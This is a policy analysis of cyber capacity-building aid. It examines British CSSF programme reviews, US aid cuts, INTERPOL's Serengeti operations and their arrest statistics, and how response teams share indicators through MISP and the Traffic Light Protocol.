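The case for standing teams is strongest for very small countries. HackerNoon's *Beyond Policy Papers*, an opinion piece by a Tongan engineer, counts three major attacks on Tonga between early 2023 and late 2025. If each took three weeks to repair, a specialist in Tonga would do this work for about a month a year, while one who covered ten such countries would do it for most of the year and get much better at it. A standing team can also practise with its hosts between emergencies. *Australia and Papua New Guinea’s state-owned enterprises practice cyber incident response*, published by the Australian High Commission in Papua New Guinea, describes RAPID doing this with state-owned companies there.

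Visits are also cheap compared with the damage. FALCON's $10 million fund could pay for 20 operations like the one at RECOPE. After an attack, a hospital needs repair most, and Fick argued that FALCON could both investigate and repair, while other American teams sent abroad could only investigate.

The objection to free emergency help is that it may replace local capacity. A finance minister who knows that Australia will send experts has less reason to pay for Tongan ones. Visiting experts in a hurry may also do all the difficult work themselves. The HackerNoon piece lists dependence on Australian teams among Tonga's weaknesses and recommends more power and resources for CERT Tonga. It also recommends putting government services on a blockchain, which is a poor idea, but its criticism of this dependence is reasonable. The $500,000 spent at RECOPE would pay for 50 years of training at $10,000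 a year, a larger annual sum than most teams in AfricaCERT's survey had.

Costa Rica is some evidence against the objection, because it received a lot of help and still built up its own staff. Tonga fits the objection better, since it still needed emergency help eight years after its agreement with Australia, but a country of 100,000 people would probably have needed that help anyway. Open Forum's *Boosting Pacific cyber capacity* argues that Pacific island states are too small, remote and short of resources to build lasting capacity without sustained outside help. A realistic aim for them may be to need less help with each attack.

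A donor could cheaply test whether a visit has taught the local staff anything. Six months later, the staff could try to restore a copy of the system from its backup while the visitors watch without touching anything. If the staff fail, the donor finds out before the next attack and can send a trainer.

Local staff would also matter if several countries needed help at once. INC Ransom's affiliates tried to attack critical systems across the Pacific, according to Kaniva Tonga's report on Khubov. AI agents that can run intrusions may make simultaneous attacks easier. If that happened, Australia would have to decide which government to help first, and the others would be on their own for at least a few days. In Tonga, the hospital had needed a company in Fiji just to find the ransom note.

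## Donor money and evaluation: the British cyber programmes

The British government grades its own cyber aid each year and has published several of the reviews, which show how one donor decides whether its help has worked. The reviewers gave high marks for delivering courses, tools and events, but were less sure that these had changed much. They also found that budgets shifted so much that some projects had little time to have an effect.

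### How the scoring works

The money came from the Conflict, Stability and Security Fund, which several ministries shared. According to the UK government's *Conflict, Stability and Security Fund* (2025), an expert team reviewed each programme every year, and at least one member had to be independent of the programme. The team scored outputs, the direct results of the work, separately from outcomes, the changes those results led to. For example, a course for fifty detectives is an output, and if the detectives then bring better evidence to court, that is an outcome.

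Scores run from 4, for meeting or exceeding expectations, down to 1, for missing most targets. Reviewers often gave outcomes a colour instead. Amber means a programme is on track but may miss its targets.

Britain had one cyber programme in 2021/22. It then split the work into a Global Cyber Programme and several regional ones, including one for Africa and one for the Indo-Pacific.

| Programme | Year | Spending | Outputs | Outcome |
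|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber and Tech Security | 2021/22 | £13.4 million | 3 | Amber |
| Global | 2022/23 | £4.9 million | 3 | Amber |
| Global | 2023/24 | £8.1 million | 4 | Amber |
| Africa | 2023/24 | £4.5 million | 4 | Amber |
| Indo-Pacific | 2023/24 | £4.8 million | 4 | Green (4) |

In Africa, the money paid for incident response training in Kenya, forensic training in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, and a share of INTERPOL's joint operations, among other things. The UK government's *CSSF Annual Review/Programme Completion Review (23/24)* for the Africa programme gave all eleven outputs the top score of 4. It also says the programme achieved "almost all" of its outputs, which is hard to reconcile with those scores. Many of the outputs were the training itself, so a project could apparently earn a 4 by holding the course.

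One of the reviewers' lessons was that every project needs its human rights assessment before work starts, so some assessments had probably come late. Late assessments are a serious lapse in a programme that trains police in digital forensics, given the risk of misuse.

The Indo-Pacific programme has the best scores, but some of its targets were easy. In the UK government's *CSSF Annual Review/Programme Completion Review (23/24)* for that region, one of the seven outputs was choosing the target countries and commissioning the projects, which is the programme's own administrative work. National cyber agencies could meet another output by improving how they detect and respond to attacks, scoping out new defences or reviewing their policies, though reviewing policies is much easier than improving detection and response.

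The green outcome score was also partly a forecast. The reviewers had evidence that the programme was "beginning to contribute" to its intermediate goals, and asked for better indicators for the following year.

Some of the goals concerned Britain more than the recipients. One of the Global programme's five aims was to demonstrate British leadership and increase British influence, and one of the Indo-Pacific programme's three aims included getting countries to adopt British positions. A good outcome score may therefore partly reflect diplomatic success, which doesn't help a hospital recover its encrypted files.

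### The 2022 cut

In 2021/22 Britain funded 40 projects, averaging about £357,000 each. They ranged from national risk assessments in Nigeria, Botswana and Zambia to online safety campaigns. The UK government's *Annual Review/Programme Completion Review (21/22)* advised running fewer projects, each clearly working towards one of four outcomes. It also advised officials to choose countries more deliberately and look harder at whether the results would last.

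The new Global programme was supposed to have £13.8 million in 2022/23. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the government cut this by 59%, to £5.6 million, according to the UK government's *Annual Review/Programme Completion Review (22/23)*. Ukraine's urgent need gave officials good reason to move money there quickly, but doing so left less for countries with no part in the war.

The published review doesn't list the projects that shrank or stopped, so there is no way to tell which countries lost most. Support for Shadowserver and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise continued, as did masterclasses for response teams in Latin America and the Caribbean. £750,000 of the remaining £5.6 million went to Britain's defence ministry for cyber exercises with other countries.

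The cut also disrupted the programme's management. Staff had to redesign the programme while helping to set up the Ukraine programme and handing projects over to the regional ones. The programme board first met in May 2023, after the financial year had ended, and the programme had no defined success criteria during that year.

The programme's budget kept changing afterwards. Officials planned to spend £17.3 million in 2024/25, more than three times the 2022/23 budget. A year later, the programme's three-year total was £9 million lower than those plans implied. Yet in 2023/24 it was allocated £6.55 million and spent £8.1 million, and it took on two large projects in the last three months of that year.

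The Global programme made a late purchase of £1.065 million of work from Shadowserver. In the UK government's *CSSF Annual Review (23/24)* for the programme, the reviewers asked for a qualified outsider to check what the money had bought and how it would lead to results. The work may have been good value, given how many teams use Shadowserver's reports, but the programme apparently lacked the expertise to judge this.

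The 2022/23 reviewers recommended projects of at least two years, with staggered end dates so that officials could still move some money without disrupting every project at once. The government has since partly followed this advice. Jarvis (2026), the security minister, announced three-year allocations but held back 20% of the money for the second and third years in case priorities changed. If officials spread the cut evenly across projects, a project promised £1 million a year could lose £400,000 of its £3 million. They could instead cancel some projects to protect others.

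### Reviews and aid budgets since 2024

The Integrated Security Fund replaced the old fund in April 2024. Its first annual report, the UK government's *Integrated Security Fund annual report 2024 to 2025* (2025), covers spending by theme but has no scores for individual programmes. The UK government's *Integrated Security Fund (ISF)* (2026) collects summaries of what programmes expect to achieve, but omits some because the work is sensitive. Scored reviews of the cyber programmes for 2024/25 or later don't seem to be public. They may still appear, since the government posted the 2021/22 reviews in January 2025, almost three years after that year ended.

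The new fund spent £124.6 million on cyber and technology in 2024/25, including work inside Britain. Only £14.4 million of this was official development assistance, which is aid meant mainly to benefit developing countries. For 2025/26, Jarvis (2025) listed £5.3 million of aid for the whole portfolio, and the plans to 2028/29 stay at about that level. By comparison, the Global, Africa and Indo-Pacific programmes together had aid allocations of £13.1 million in 2023/24.

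This is a drop of about 60%, though the real loss may be smaller. Some projects could have moved to other budgets, and money that doesn't count as aid can also pay for work abroad. But other aid budgets have little to spare. British aid to Africa fell from £1.55 billion to £1.37 billion in 2025/26, according to ONE's *FCDO Annual Report 2024-25*.

### Outcome harvesting

In 2022/23 the British programmes adopted outcome harvesting, in which evaluators look for a change in what somebody does, such as a ministry adopting a new policy, and then work backwards to establish whether the project helped bring it about. Most evaluators start instead with a project's targets and check whether it met them. In outcome harvesting, evaluators should also ask people outside the project to confirm the account. The British programmes call the resulting account a change story and rate how much the project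 contributed.

In one of these stories, a British-funded digital hub worked with Omani institutions from 2021 on a framework for the country's cybersecurity workforce. Oman piloted the framework in 2022/23, and its labour ministry then adopted it. According to the next year's stories, the company Plexal helped put the resulting strategy into practice and build its requirements into university courses.

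The story is good evidence that Britain contributed, because the hub worked on the same framework that the ministry adopted. It is much weaker evidence that Oman would have had no framework otherwise, because Oman is rich and could have hired its own consultants. The story also ends before the most important result, which is whether Omani employers find it easier to recruit and keep qualified people.

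Outcome harvesting suits work like this fairly well. Oman has only one labour ministry, so an evaluator can't compare it with a similar one that got no help. The Indo-Pacific reviewers also wanted a flexible method because regional programmes have unplanned effects that a fixed list of targets would miss.

A project that changed nothing produces no story, so the number of stories doesn't show how often projects succeed. The Global programme reported eleven stories in 2023/24, which could be an excellent result from twelve attempts or a poor one from fifty. Three were about Oman, and two others came from the same conference in Ghana. One of those two was about collecting the pledges people had made there.

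Reviewers also used a generous method to turn stories into scores in 2022/23. They matched six stories to the programme's intended outcomes and rated an outcome amber or better if it had at least one story, and lower otherwise. One success could therefore raise an outcome's rating, however many projects had failed. The reviewers knew this was unsatisfactory and asked officials to define how many stories, and of what significance, would be enough. Publishing a list of the projects that produced no stories would help just as much.

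### Baselines and comparison groups

The field of cyber capacity building spends large sums, but evidence of its effectiveness "remains weak", according to Sheriff (2025) in *A Tale of Two Conferences*, a post on a Royal Holloway research blog. Randomised trials are very rare, and there is little usable data on impact. Some practitioners think the results are too diffuse to measure, or would rather not spend a tight budget on measuring them. Few professional evaluators study the field either. At a British evaluation conference with talks on education, policing and health, Sheriff heard no mention of cybersecurity.

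Donors therefore tend to report how many people they reached. The ITU reports that one project for women in cybersecurity received 1,002 applications and had 245 participants from 50 countries. Like the Dakar school's attendance figures, these numbers don't measure what the participants could do afterwards. With an average of about five participants per country, even a very good course might make little difference to a national team.

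To measure an effect, an evaluator needs a baseline measurement taken before the help arrives, and preferably a comparison group that didn't get the help. In 2023/24 the British reviewers recommended that the Global programme assess recipients' capacity at the beginning and end of each project, which would provide the baseline. A before-and-after comparison is still risky on its own, because a police unit may improve for another reason, such as getting a better commander the same year.

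Suppose 40 police units want forensic training and a donor has places for 20 this year. The donor could choose the first 20 by lot and train the rest next year. Just before the second course, all 40 would work through the same mock case. If 15 of the trained units recovered usable evidence and only 7 of the others did, the course probably caused the difference, since chance alone would produce a gap that large in favour of the trained units only about once in 80 tries. Every unit would still get the training, so the main extra cost would be the mock case.

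This wouldn't work for a national response team, because a country has only one. A donor could start work with different countries in different years and give all of them the same exercise every year. Ten countries would be too few for a firm answer, but the results would be better evidence than a count of certificates.

The University of Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC) has been trying to improve the evaluation of cyber capacity building with Royal Holloway and a partner called Integrity. According to GCSCC's *Cyber Capacity Building Impact Evaluation*, people in the field don't agree on what kinds of help exist, whom each is for or what results to expect. Two evaluators can therefore study similar courses and produce findings that nobody can combine.

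In an early 2024 proposal, GCSCC planned to define common categories, map existing evaluations and build a database of ways to measure results. It would then advise which methods suit which kinds of project. The team aimed to have practical tools ready for a conference in Geneva in 2025, but warned that it couldn't deliver everything without more money or help. Sheriff spoke at that conference and still found very little overlap between evaluation and cyber capacity building.

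The evidence about capacity itself is more encouraging. *Cybersecurity Capacity Building*, a comparison of 73 countries, found that those with more mature cybersecurity had better outcomes, even after allowing for other differences between them. This finding supports the goal of the aid but does not show that any particular programme achieves it, because a country can also become more capable by spending its own money.

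The cheapest way to improve the evaluations would be to check the results again later. The Africa reviewers recommended tracking the results of the 2023/24 projects until at least March 2026. If officials did so, they now have two years of information on whether the Kenyan responders and Nigerian investigators still use what they learned. Publishing it would be more useful than another set of output scores.

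### The American withdrawal

Britain's cuts came as the United States, the world's largest donor, was closing its aid agency, USAID. On 26 February 2025 the State Department announced that it had ended 5,800 USAID awards and 4,100 of its own grants, according to Human Rights Watch's *Trump Administration Guts Foreign Aid* (2025). *USAID Cuts Demolish Cyber Assistance to U.S. Allies and Partners* (2025), an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief by two think-tank researchers who support cyber aid, reports that more than a dozen of the cancelled projects, worth over $175 million, concerned cybersecurity and secure networks. That total may include money USAID had already spent.

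More than half of it was a single five-year, $95 million contract with IBM for countries including Albania, Moldova, Azerbaijan and Kosovo. IBM was to train security staff and help build operations centres. USAID could also direct it to send a response team within 72 hours of an attack (Washington Technology, *IBM contract for overseas cyber assistance canned amid USAID shutdown*, 2025). The cancellation therefore ended both the emergency help and the training that might have reduced the need for it.

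The State Department also had a new $50 million fund for cyber and digital projects. According to The Cipher Brief's *How Trump's Foreign Aid Freeze Could Set Back U.S. Cybersecurity*, the aid freeze stopped much of the fund's work but spared FALCON, the rapid-response programme that had helped Costa Rica's fuel company. Costa Rica's longer-term aid also survived, because Secretary of State Marco Rubio issued a waiver after the country's leaders intervened. A poorer country with less influence in Washington would have found it harder to get a waiver.

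In January 2026 the United States left the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, the platform that had commissioned the AfricaCERT-led staffing survey. In a memorandum of 7 January, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), the president listed the forum among 66 bodies and told American agencies to withdraw "as soon as possible".

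The United States had helped found the forum, sat on its steering committee and paid for coordination work in the western Balkans, the Pacific and Southeast Asia. In Just Security's *U.S. Withdrawal from International Cyber Organizations Weakens Global Cooperation Against Cyber Threats*, a former president of the forum describes this role and expects the departure to harm the forum significantly, a prediction that is informed but hardly neutral.

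The administration gave no reason specific to the forum. *America's Cyber Withdrawal Needs a Replacement* (ITIF, 2026) summarises the administration's general complaint that such bodies are duplicative, inefficient and out of line with American priorities. There is some truth in the charge of duplication. *Between Ambition and Pragmatism* (Barmpaliou and Pawlak, 2025) describes a fragmented field in which separate communities fail to combine their knowledge and money. But the forum exists to help donors avoid duplicating one another's work, so leaving it will probably make the problem worse.

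### Who pays now

No other donor has clearly taken over the American share. The European Union extended its expert network, EU CyberNet, until 2028 with a budget of €6.6 million, according to the European Commission's *EU CyberNet enters second phase to strengthen global cyber resilience* (2025). The network offers training and technical assistance on request and has a new focus on the Indo-Pacific. Its budget averages less than €2 million a year, compared with $19 million for the IBM contract alone, though it is one of several European programmes.

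Asia and the Pacific have more donors. Japan supports a training centre in Bangkok, Singapore runs one of its own, South Korea trains specialists from across Southeast Asia, and Australia and New Zealand fund work in the Pacific. All of these programmes began before the American cuts, so they aren't evidence that anyone has replaced the lost money. They also favour the donors' neighbours, so they do little to help Malawi.

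Barmpaliou and Pawlak point out that the part of government that pays for a project often shapes its aims and choice of countries. Britain's fund, for example, now focuses on Russia, Iran, threats from the Asia-Pacific, organised crime and terrorism. An African response team might get money from it by stressing the criminals who also target British victims, but it would find it harder to get help for a provincial hospital's backups.

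The United States still helps countries it chooses. *Resetting Cyber Relations with the United States* (Pawlak and Painter, 2026) names Ukraine, Moldova and the western Balkans, and suggests that the administration's interest in online fraud could lead to joint work in Laos, Cambodia and Myanmar, where many scam compounds operate. The US agreement in September 2026 to fund a study of Tonga's networks is another direct deal. Such deals can be quick and generous, but a small state has to negotiate each one alone.

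Several American experts told The Cipher Brief that China would fill the gap and use it to promote its own technology companies. This is plausible, since China already spends heavily on technology training abroad, but the experts gave no example of China taking over a cancelled cyber project. Pawlak and Painter also doubt that a group of smaller donors could replace the United States, because there is little evidence that those donors could agree and coordinate.

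A response team can't control a donor's budget, but it can ask the donor to pay for several years of software licences at the start of a project. If the donor later cuts its budget, the team could lose next year's training course but would still have the licences already paid for.

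## Shared intelligence and joint arrests: INTERPOL's operations in Africa

The African Joint Operation against Cybercrime, which Britain has funded since 2021, is one project that has survived the cuts. INTERPOL collects leads on criminals, passes them to police across Africa and coordinates the raids. In its latest big operation, Serengeti III, police arrested 1,462 people in the summer of 2026. The project gets useful leads to police who might never have seen them. It is much harder to tell what the arrests achieved, because INTERPOL publishes almost nothing about what happens to the suspects.

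### A small desk for a large continent

INTERPOL set up the project's operations desk to help 49 African countries (INTERPOL, 2021). The project had £2.9 million for its first phase, from 2021 to 2023 (INTERPOL, *Project AFJOC*, 2023), and £2.68 million for its second, in 2024 and 2025 (INTERPOL, *AFJOC*). A third phase has followed. Funding over the first two phases averaged £1.1 million a year, or about £23,000 per country, which is less than a new police constable earns in Britain.

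Five INTERPOL specialist officers cover all 54 African countries from bureaus in Nairobi, Abidjan, Harare and Yaoundé, according to *Building trust to fight cybercrime in Africa*, an INTERPOL interview with one of them. That is about eleven countries per officer. With so few people, their desk can't investigate cases for member countries, but it can make sure that leads reach somebody who can act on them.

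The leads come from INTERPOL's intelligence unit in Singapore, police in a member country or private companies. In one case, the security company Group-IB noticed emails carrying malware to banks and mobile banking services. INTERPOL worked on the case with Group-IB and the Ivorian police, and the US Secret Service contributed intelligence. The Ivorian investigation led to the arrest of a key suspect linked to OPERA1ER, a gang that INTERPOL believes attacked targets in 15 countries. The Ivorian police could hardly have assembled this information from their own records.

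### Serengeti III from training to debriefing

Before each operation, INTERPOL trains investigators in the kinds of crime they will be looking for. The workshops before Serengeti 2.0 in 2025 covered searching public sources, tracing cryptocurrency and analysing ransomware. INTERPOL said this training contributed directly to the results. That is plausible, but nobody compared the trained investigators with untrained ones.

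Companies then supply data. For Serengeti III, they included Group-IB, Kaspersky, Fortinet, Team Cymru and Meta, according to Alwihda Info's *Opération Serengeti III* (2026). A security company sees attacks on its customers' computers worldwide, and Meta can see which accounts are running a scam on its platforms. The companies get good publicity in return. Gibson's *Kaspersky helps Interpol make a dent in African cybercrime* (2026) credits Kaspersky with helping to arrest all 1,462 suspects, but there is no public count of how many arrests depended on its data.

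INTERPOL sent the resulting intelligence to investigators in 20 African countries and the United States before the operation began, according to its *Cybercrime crackdown in Africa nets 1,462 arrests, recovers over USD 105 million* (2026). The intelligence consisted of suspicious domains, internet addresses and command-and-control servers, which send instructions to infected computers. An investigator who receives an internet address still has to find out from a telecom operator or hosting company who was using it, and then connect that customer to a crime.

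The raids ran from 29 June to 31 August. In Uganda, police arrested 365 foreigners in two fraud rings that used call centres and fake trading platforms to persuade pensioners to invest. The victims were in Asia, according to *Africa cybercrime crackdown nets 1,462 arrests and over $105 million* (Pogorelec, 2026). Angolan investigators closed two illegal cryptocurrency mines and arrested nine people. In Nigeria, police arrested one suspect who had collected about 2.1 million email addresses and another over an investment scam. Police arrested 30 people in the Republic of Congo, and authorities broke up a loan-app scheme in Tanzania and a car-import scam in Gabon.

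INTERPOL mentions AI only as part of the wider threat and does not link it to any of these cases. Franck Kié, a cybersecurity consultant, told Radio France Internationale that AI makes it easier for criminals to impersonate others. He also welcomed the operation as a sign that police now pursue and catch more of them. The same report, allAfrica's *Afrique* (2026), states that the Nigerian ring fraudulently gained access to more than two million work email addresses, but INTERPOL described a list of addresses, which is far less serious than access to the accounts.

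After an operation, the countries meet to compare methods and discuss what to improve. INTERPOL's officer describes "healthy competition" at the meetings before an operation, with each country aiming for the best results. This probably motivates people, but if a country's result is mainly its number of arrests, the easiest way to do well is to raid a building with many people in it.

### Eight operations side by side

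Police have made about 5,500 arrests in the project's African operations since 2024. The figures for the first Serengeti come from ABC News' *Interpol clamps down on cybercrime and arrests over 1,000 suspects in Africa* and Teiss' *Interpol cybercrime crackdown in Africa leads to 1,200 arrests, $97 million seized*, which also covers the first Red Card. Most of the other figures come from INTERPOL's releases and its African threat report, published in June (INTERPOL, 2026).

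| Operation | Dates | Countries | Arrests | Money recovered | Victims identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serengeti | Sept–Oct 2024 | 19 | 1,006 | Unclear | 35,000 |
| Contender 2.0 | 2024 | Fewer than 14 | 8 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Red Card | Nov 2024–Feb 2025 | 7 | 306 | Unclear | More than 5,000 |
| Serengeti 2.0 | June–Aug 2025 | 19 | 1,209 | $97.4 million | 87,858 |
| Contender 3.0 | July–Aug 2025 | 14 | 260 | $105,000 or $2.8 million | About 1,500 |
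| Sentinel | Oct–Nov 2025 | 19 | 574 | About $3 million | Unclear |
| Red Card 2.0 | Dec 2025–Jan 2026 | 16 | 651 | $4.3 million | 1,247 |
| Serengeti III | June–Aug 2026 | 21 | 1,462 | $105 million | 65,929 |

Before the first Serengeti, INTERPOL's cybercrime operations in Africa had led to 25 arrests in two years, according to SecurityWeek. Police arrested 1,006 people during that two-month operation. INTERPOL's Enrique Hernandez Gonzalez attributed the increase partly to countries getting better at working with intelligence.

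That may be right, but the project's annual budget had grown by less than 40%, so money can't explain a jump of this size. Some of the increase could come from a change in which arrests are counted. A police force that already planned to raid a call centre in September can report the arrests as part of Serengeti. INTERPOL could settle this by publishing how many arrests began with a lead it had supplied.

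The increase in arrests between 2025 and 2026 depends on Uganda, which wasn't on the list of participants in Serengeti 2.0 and made 365 arrests in Serengeti III, a quarter of the total. The other countries made 1,097 arrests, 9% fewer than the 2025 total.

### Where the numbers go wrong

The 2026 threat report mistakenly gives the number of arrests in Serengeti 2.0 as 120. Its footnote cites the original release from August 2025, in which INTERPOL announced 1,209 arrests, so somebody probably dropped the last digit.

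The mistake seems to have affected other parts of the report. INTERPOL calls Sentinel, with 574 arrests, the largest coordinated cybercrime crackdown in African history. Police had arrested twice as many people in Serengeti 2.0 a few months earlier. INTERPOL also credits its recent operations with "more than 1,500 arrests". The four operations it describes add up to 1,605 arrests with the wrong figure and 2,694 with the right one. The report also dates Serengeti 2.0 to early 2025 instead of the summer.

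The sources also disagree about how much money police recovered in Contender 3.0. INTERPOL's officer said $105,000, whereas the threat report gives $2.8 million, about 27 times as much. The larger figure is probably what the victims lost. A government that used the threat report to decide whether such operations pay for themselves would greatly overestimate what this one recovered.

About 95% of the money recovered in the table comes from two operations, Serengeti 2.0 and Serengeti III. INTERPOL doesn't explain what "recovered" includes. In 2025, Angola confiscated mining and computer equipment worth more than $37 million and earmarked it to help supply electricity to poor areas. If the $97.4 million recovered includes this equipment, more than a third of it was not going to be returned to fraud victims.

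The $105 million from 2026 is even harder to trace. The cases INTERPOL describes include $1 million of electrical equipment in Angola and $2.4 million that investigators followed through a Nigerian scam, much of it already laundered. INTERPOL does not explain the other $100 million or so. It may well be frozen bank accounts, which would be a very good result, but no one can check unless INTERPOL lists the biggest recoveries.

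Most of the "10,909 malicious networks" are probably servers, domains and internet addresses, since INTERPOL called a similar total "infrastructures" in 2025. They can't be gangs, because that would mean more than seven gangs for every person arrested. Taking them offline protects people for a while, but a criminal can register a new domain within minutes for a few dollars. It would help to know how many of the 10,909 were replaced within a month.

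### What happened to the suspects in Uganda

The Ugandan arrests show how little an arrest count can reveal. On 9 and 10 July 2026, security forces detained Chinese nationals at two hotels near Entebbe. *Chinese nationals arrested in Entebbe face deportation* (Luwemba, 2026) reports that officials first gave the number as 365 and then corrected it to 367. These are very likely the same people as INTERPOL's 365, since the first number and the dates match, though neither INTERPOL nor Luwemba makes the connection.

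The interior ministry's spokesman said they had been working without permits while on visitor visas. The ministry didn't accuse them of fraud at the time. It planned to bring them before a court on "appropriate" criminal charges and then deport those who were in the country illegally. Investigators were still trying to work out what the seized devices and servers were for.

By October, INTERPOL was describing two sophisticated fraud rings, and investigators may have found good evidence of fraud by then. But published verdicts are hard to find, so it is impossible to tell how many of the 365 ran a scam, how many worked in one and how many had only broken immigration rules. Deportation also has a serious drawback for the victims in Asia, because Ugandan prosecutors can't easily try suspects who have left the country, and those suspects may be free to start again elsewhere unless China prosecutes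 them.

Some people who work in scam centres are prisoners there. *Kampala’s scam compound is a warning to beware of juicy job offers* (Kisakye, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Ugandan authorities detained 231 foreigners in a walled compound in Kampala that had its own restaurant and was built to stop people leaving. Young Ugandans also accept fake job offers abroad and end up in scam compounds, according to the minister Juma Witonze Kisekka in allAfrica's *Uganda Calls for Stronger Global Action Against Online Scams* (2026). He asked other countries to protect people forced to take part in scams. To give foreigners the same protection, Uganda would have to screen those it arrests for signs of coercion, and an operation that did this well might report fewer suspects.

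In June 2024, a Zambian court sentenced 22 Chinese nationals to up to 11 years in prison, about two months after a raid on a call centre in Lusaka. The raid wasn't part of Serengeti, but the case suggests that a country with limited resources can win convictions quickly in a large scam case, at least when the defendants plead guilty.

### Better measures than arrests

An arrest shows that police found a suspect and were willing to act, which matters in a unit that has never made a cybercrime arrest. It doesn't prove that the suspect was guilty or that crime fell afterwards. The effect on crime depends partly on who is arrested, because a gang can replace a hundred callers much more easily than the two people who launder its money.

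INTERPOL's Jackal operations, a separate series against West African crime groups such as Black Axe, show how arrest counts can mislead. Police arrested 300 people, seized $3 million and blocked 720 bank accounts in Jackal III in 2024, according to ABC News' *Interpol arrests 300 people in a global crackdown*. They arrested only 58 in Jackal IV, which ran until June 2026 and concentrated on money laundering and high-value targets, according to INTERPOL's *58 arrests in global effort to dismantle West African organized crime groups*. Jackal IV could still have done more damage to the gangs than Jackal III if those 58 include the people who moved the money.

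INTERPOL advises national police to report cases resolved, assets recovered, infrastructure disrupted and evidence that courts accept. The list doesn't include arrests, although they appear in the headline of nearly every announcement.

The courts have now had two years to handle the cases of the 1,006 people arrested in the first Operation Serengeti. INTERPOL could pick 100 of those people at random and ask the countries involved who was charged with fraud, convicted, acquitted, deported or released. Five officers could probably do this in a few weeks. The arrest counts would deserve much more weight if 60 of the 100 had been convicted than if five had.

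### How response teams share indicators

A national response team can often stop the next attack without knowing who the attacker is, as long as it gets indicators of compromise in a form it can load directly into its systems.

Many teams share indicators through MISP, free software that began in the Belgian military in 2011. Luxembourg's response centre, CIRCL, now leads its development. Suppose the team that helped the provincial hospital wants to warn others. It creates an entry for the attack and adds the server's address, the fingerprint of the malicious file and the sender of the fake invoice. It leaves out the hospital's name and chooses whether the entry is visible to its own staff, one group of teams, or everyone connected to the system.

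MISP then copies the entry to the other teams' servers. If a team in another country already has the same address in an old case, the software links the two automatically. The receiving team can export the address to a firewall, which blocks it. It can also report that it has seen the attacker too. MISP also has lists of well-known harmless addresses, so that analysts don't block Google by accident.

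The sender adds a handling label to limit who may read the information. Most teams use the Traffic Light Protocol, which FIRST maintains.

| Label | Who may read it |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it |
| TLP:AMBER | People in the organisation and its clients who need it |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider professional community |
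| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

A separate set of labels in MISP covers what the recipient may do with shared information. For example, connecting to an intruder's server may alert the intruder, so the sender can ask for passive checks only. This partly settles the old argument between a response team that wants to warn everybody and a detective who wants to keep watching the intruder.

These labels don't stop a recipient from forwarding even a TLP:RED message to a friend, and the only penalty may be that nobody sends the recipient's team anything sensitive again. A national team also has to be careful with TLP:AMBER+STRICT, which doesn't allow it to pass a warning on to a hospital outside its own organisation, even if the hospital is the one in danger.

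### Why poor states receive more than they send

Nobody seems to have published a count of which states send indicators and which receive them, but poor states very probably receive more than they send. To produce an indicator, a team needs logs from the victim, somebody who can analyse the malicious file, and time to write up the result. Security companies collect most of their data from paying customers, who are mostly in richer countries. International gangs have also usually attacked somewhere else first, so a company or a larger team may already have the addresses they use.

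Luxembourg loses nothing when Malawi copies an address from it, so this imbalance is less unfair than it sounds. Receiving information is a sensible way for a five-person team to start, unless its partners insist on getting something in return, as some teams in Dominioni and Hinkel's study do.

The main drawback of relying on foreign companies for intelligence is that they miss local crime. A company may know every server that a Russian ransomware gang uses but have no information about a mobile-money scam in Chichewa. A small team could share the phone numbers, account names and fake loan apps from its own cases, which take less skill to collect than malware. Its neighbours would probably find these more useful than another copy of a global list.

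### The Counter Ransomware Initiative

The International Counter Ransomware Initiative is a group of governments and organisations that the White House first brought together in 2021. Its members cooperate on policy as well as investigations. In their 2023 joint statement, they announced two platforms for sharing indicators. Lithuania runs one using MISP, and Israel and the United Arab Emirates built the other, Crystal Ball.

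INTERPOL's channel reaches many more countries than the initiative does. All 196 INTERPOL members can use I-24/7, its secure police messaging network, while the initiative's 2024 joint statement listed 68 members, including INTERPOL and several other organisations. Police can also use INTERPOL's channel for any crime, including a cloned-voice fraud unrelated to ransomware. The initiative suits a response team better, because its platforms carry technical data that the team can use to block an attack even if nobody opens a criminal case.

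Only three of the members in 2024 were low-income countries by the World Bank's classification: Chad, Rwanda and Sierra Leone. Chad is also missing from the August 2025 list of national response teams, so it may have had access to two sharing platforms but no national team to monitor them. A richer member could offer to monitor the platforms for Chad and phone its government about anything urgent, which would be more useful than access to another platform.

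INTERPOL's operations include more low-income countries, but not many. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, The Gambia, Mozambique, Rwanda and Uganda took part in Serengeti III. Chad, which had joined Serengeti 2.0, was not on the 2026 list, nor were Malawi, Togo or Sierra Leone. Public figures on how much any country uses the initiative's platforms are hard to find, so it is unclear whether membership in the initiative makes up for missing an operation.

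### What blocks sharing

Trust is the most obvious obstacle. Kaspersky was one of the partners in Serengeti III. The United States, which also took part, banned sales of Kaspersky's software in 2024 because it feared Russian influence over the company. INTERPOL can pass on a lead from a source that the recipient wouldn't deal with directly, but the recipient still has to decide whether to believe it.

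Some information never leaves the country that holds it because an intelligence agency has classified it, and few people in a small foreign team will have the clearance to read it. The agency can often remove the secret part, which is usually how the agency got the information, and release only the address to block. An official there must be willing to approve the release, and the attacker may have stopped using that address by then.

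Data protection law can also slow information sharing. In the European Union, an internet address can count as personal data, so a European team needs a legal basis for sending a list of addresses to a country with weaker protection. EU law accepts network security as a legitimate reason to handle such data, but a cautious lawyer may still refuse, especially if the receiving police force has a record of misusing personal information. Sharing an indicator is much easier than obtaining evidence for a trial, which usually takes a formal request.

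The biggest problem for the poorest teams is probably a lack of people to read the indicators they receive. If a team received 5,000 indicators a day and spent one minute on each, it would need more than ten people for that task alone. INTERPOL's own channels are also "often overwhelmed, under-resourced", according to its threat report, and can't get around national legal barriers.

The police and the response team within one country may not share much information either. INTERPOL found that in many countries the two have no standard procedure for working together, and that cooperation was weakest in Central Africa. A lead from Singapore can therefore reach a police headquarters in a day but take weeks to reach the national response team nearby.

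### Which remedies work

The evidence is strongest for asking a team to do one specific thing, as in the 2018 name-server campaign and when the Ivorian police received intelligence on OPERA1ER. Neither effort had a control group, but both had more encouraging results than the daily lists did against BadCandy in Côte d'Ivoire.

Software can do most of the reading. A team can set MISP to discard old indicators, send reliable ones straight to a firewall and show an analyst only those that match something in the country. This saves time, and MISP is free to download. But a bad indicator can then block a harmless website without anyone reviewing it, so a team should start with a few sources it trusts.

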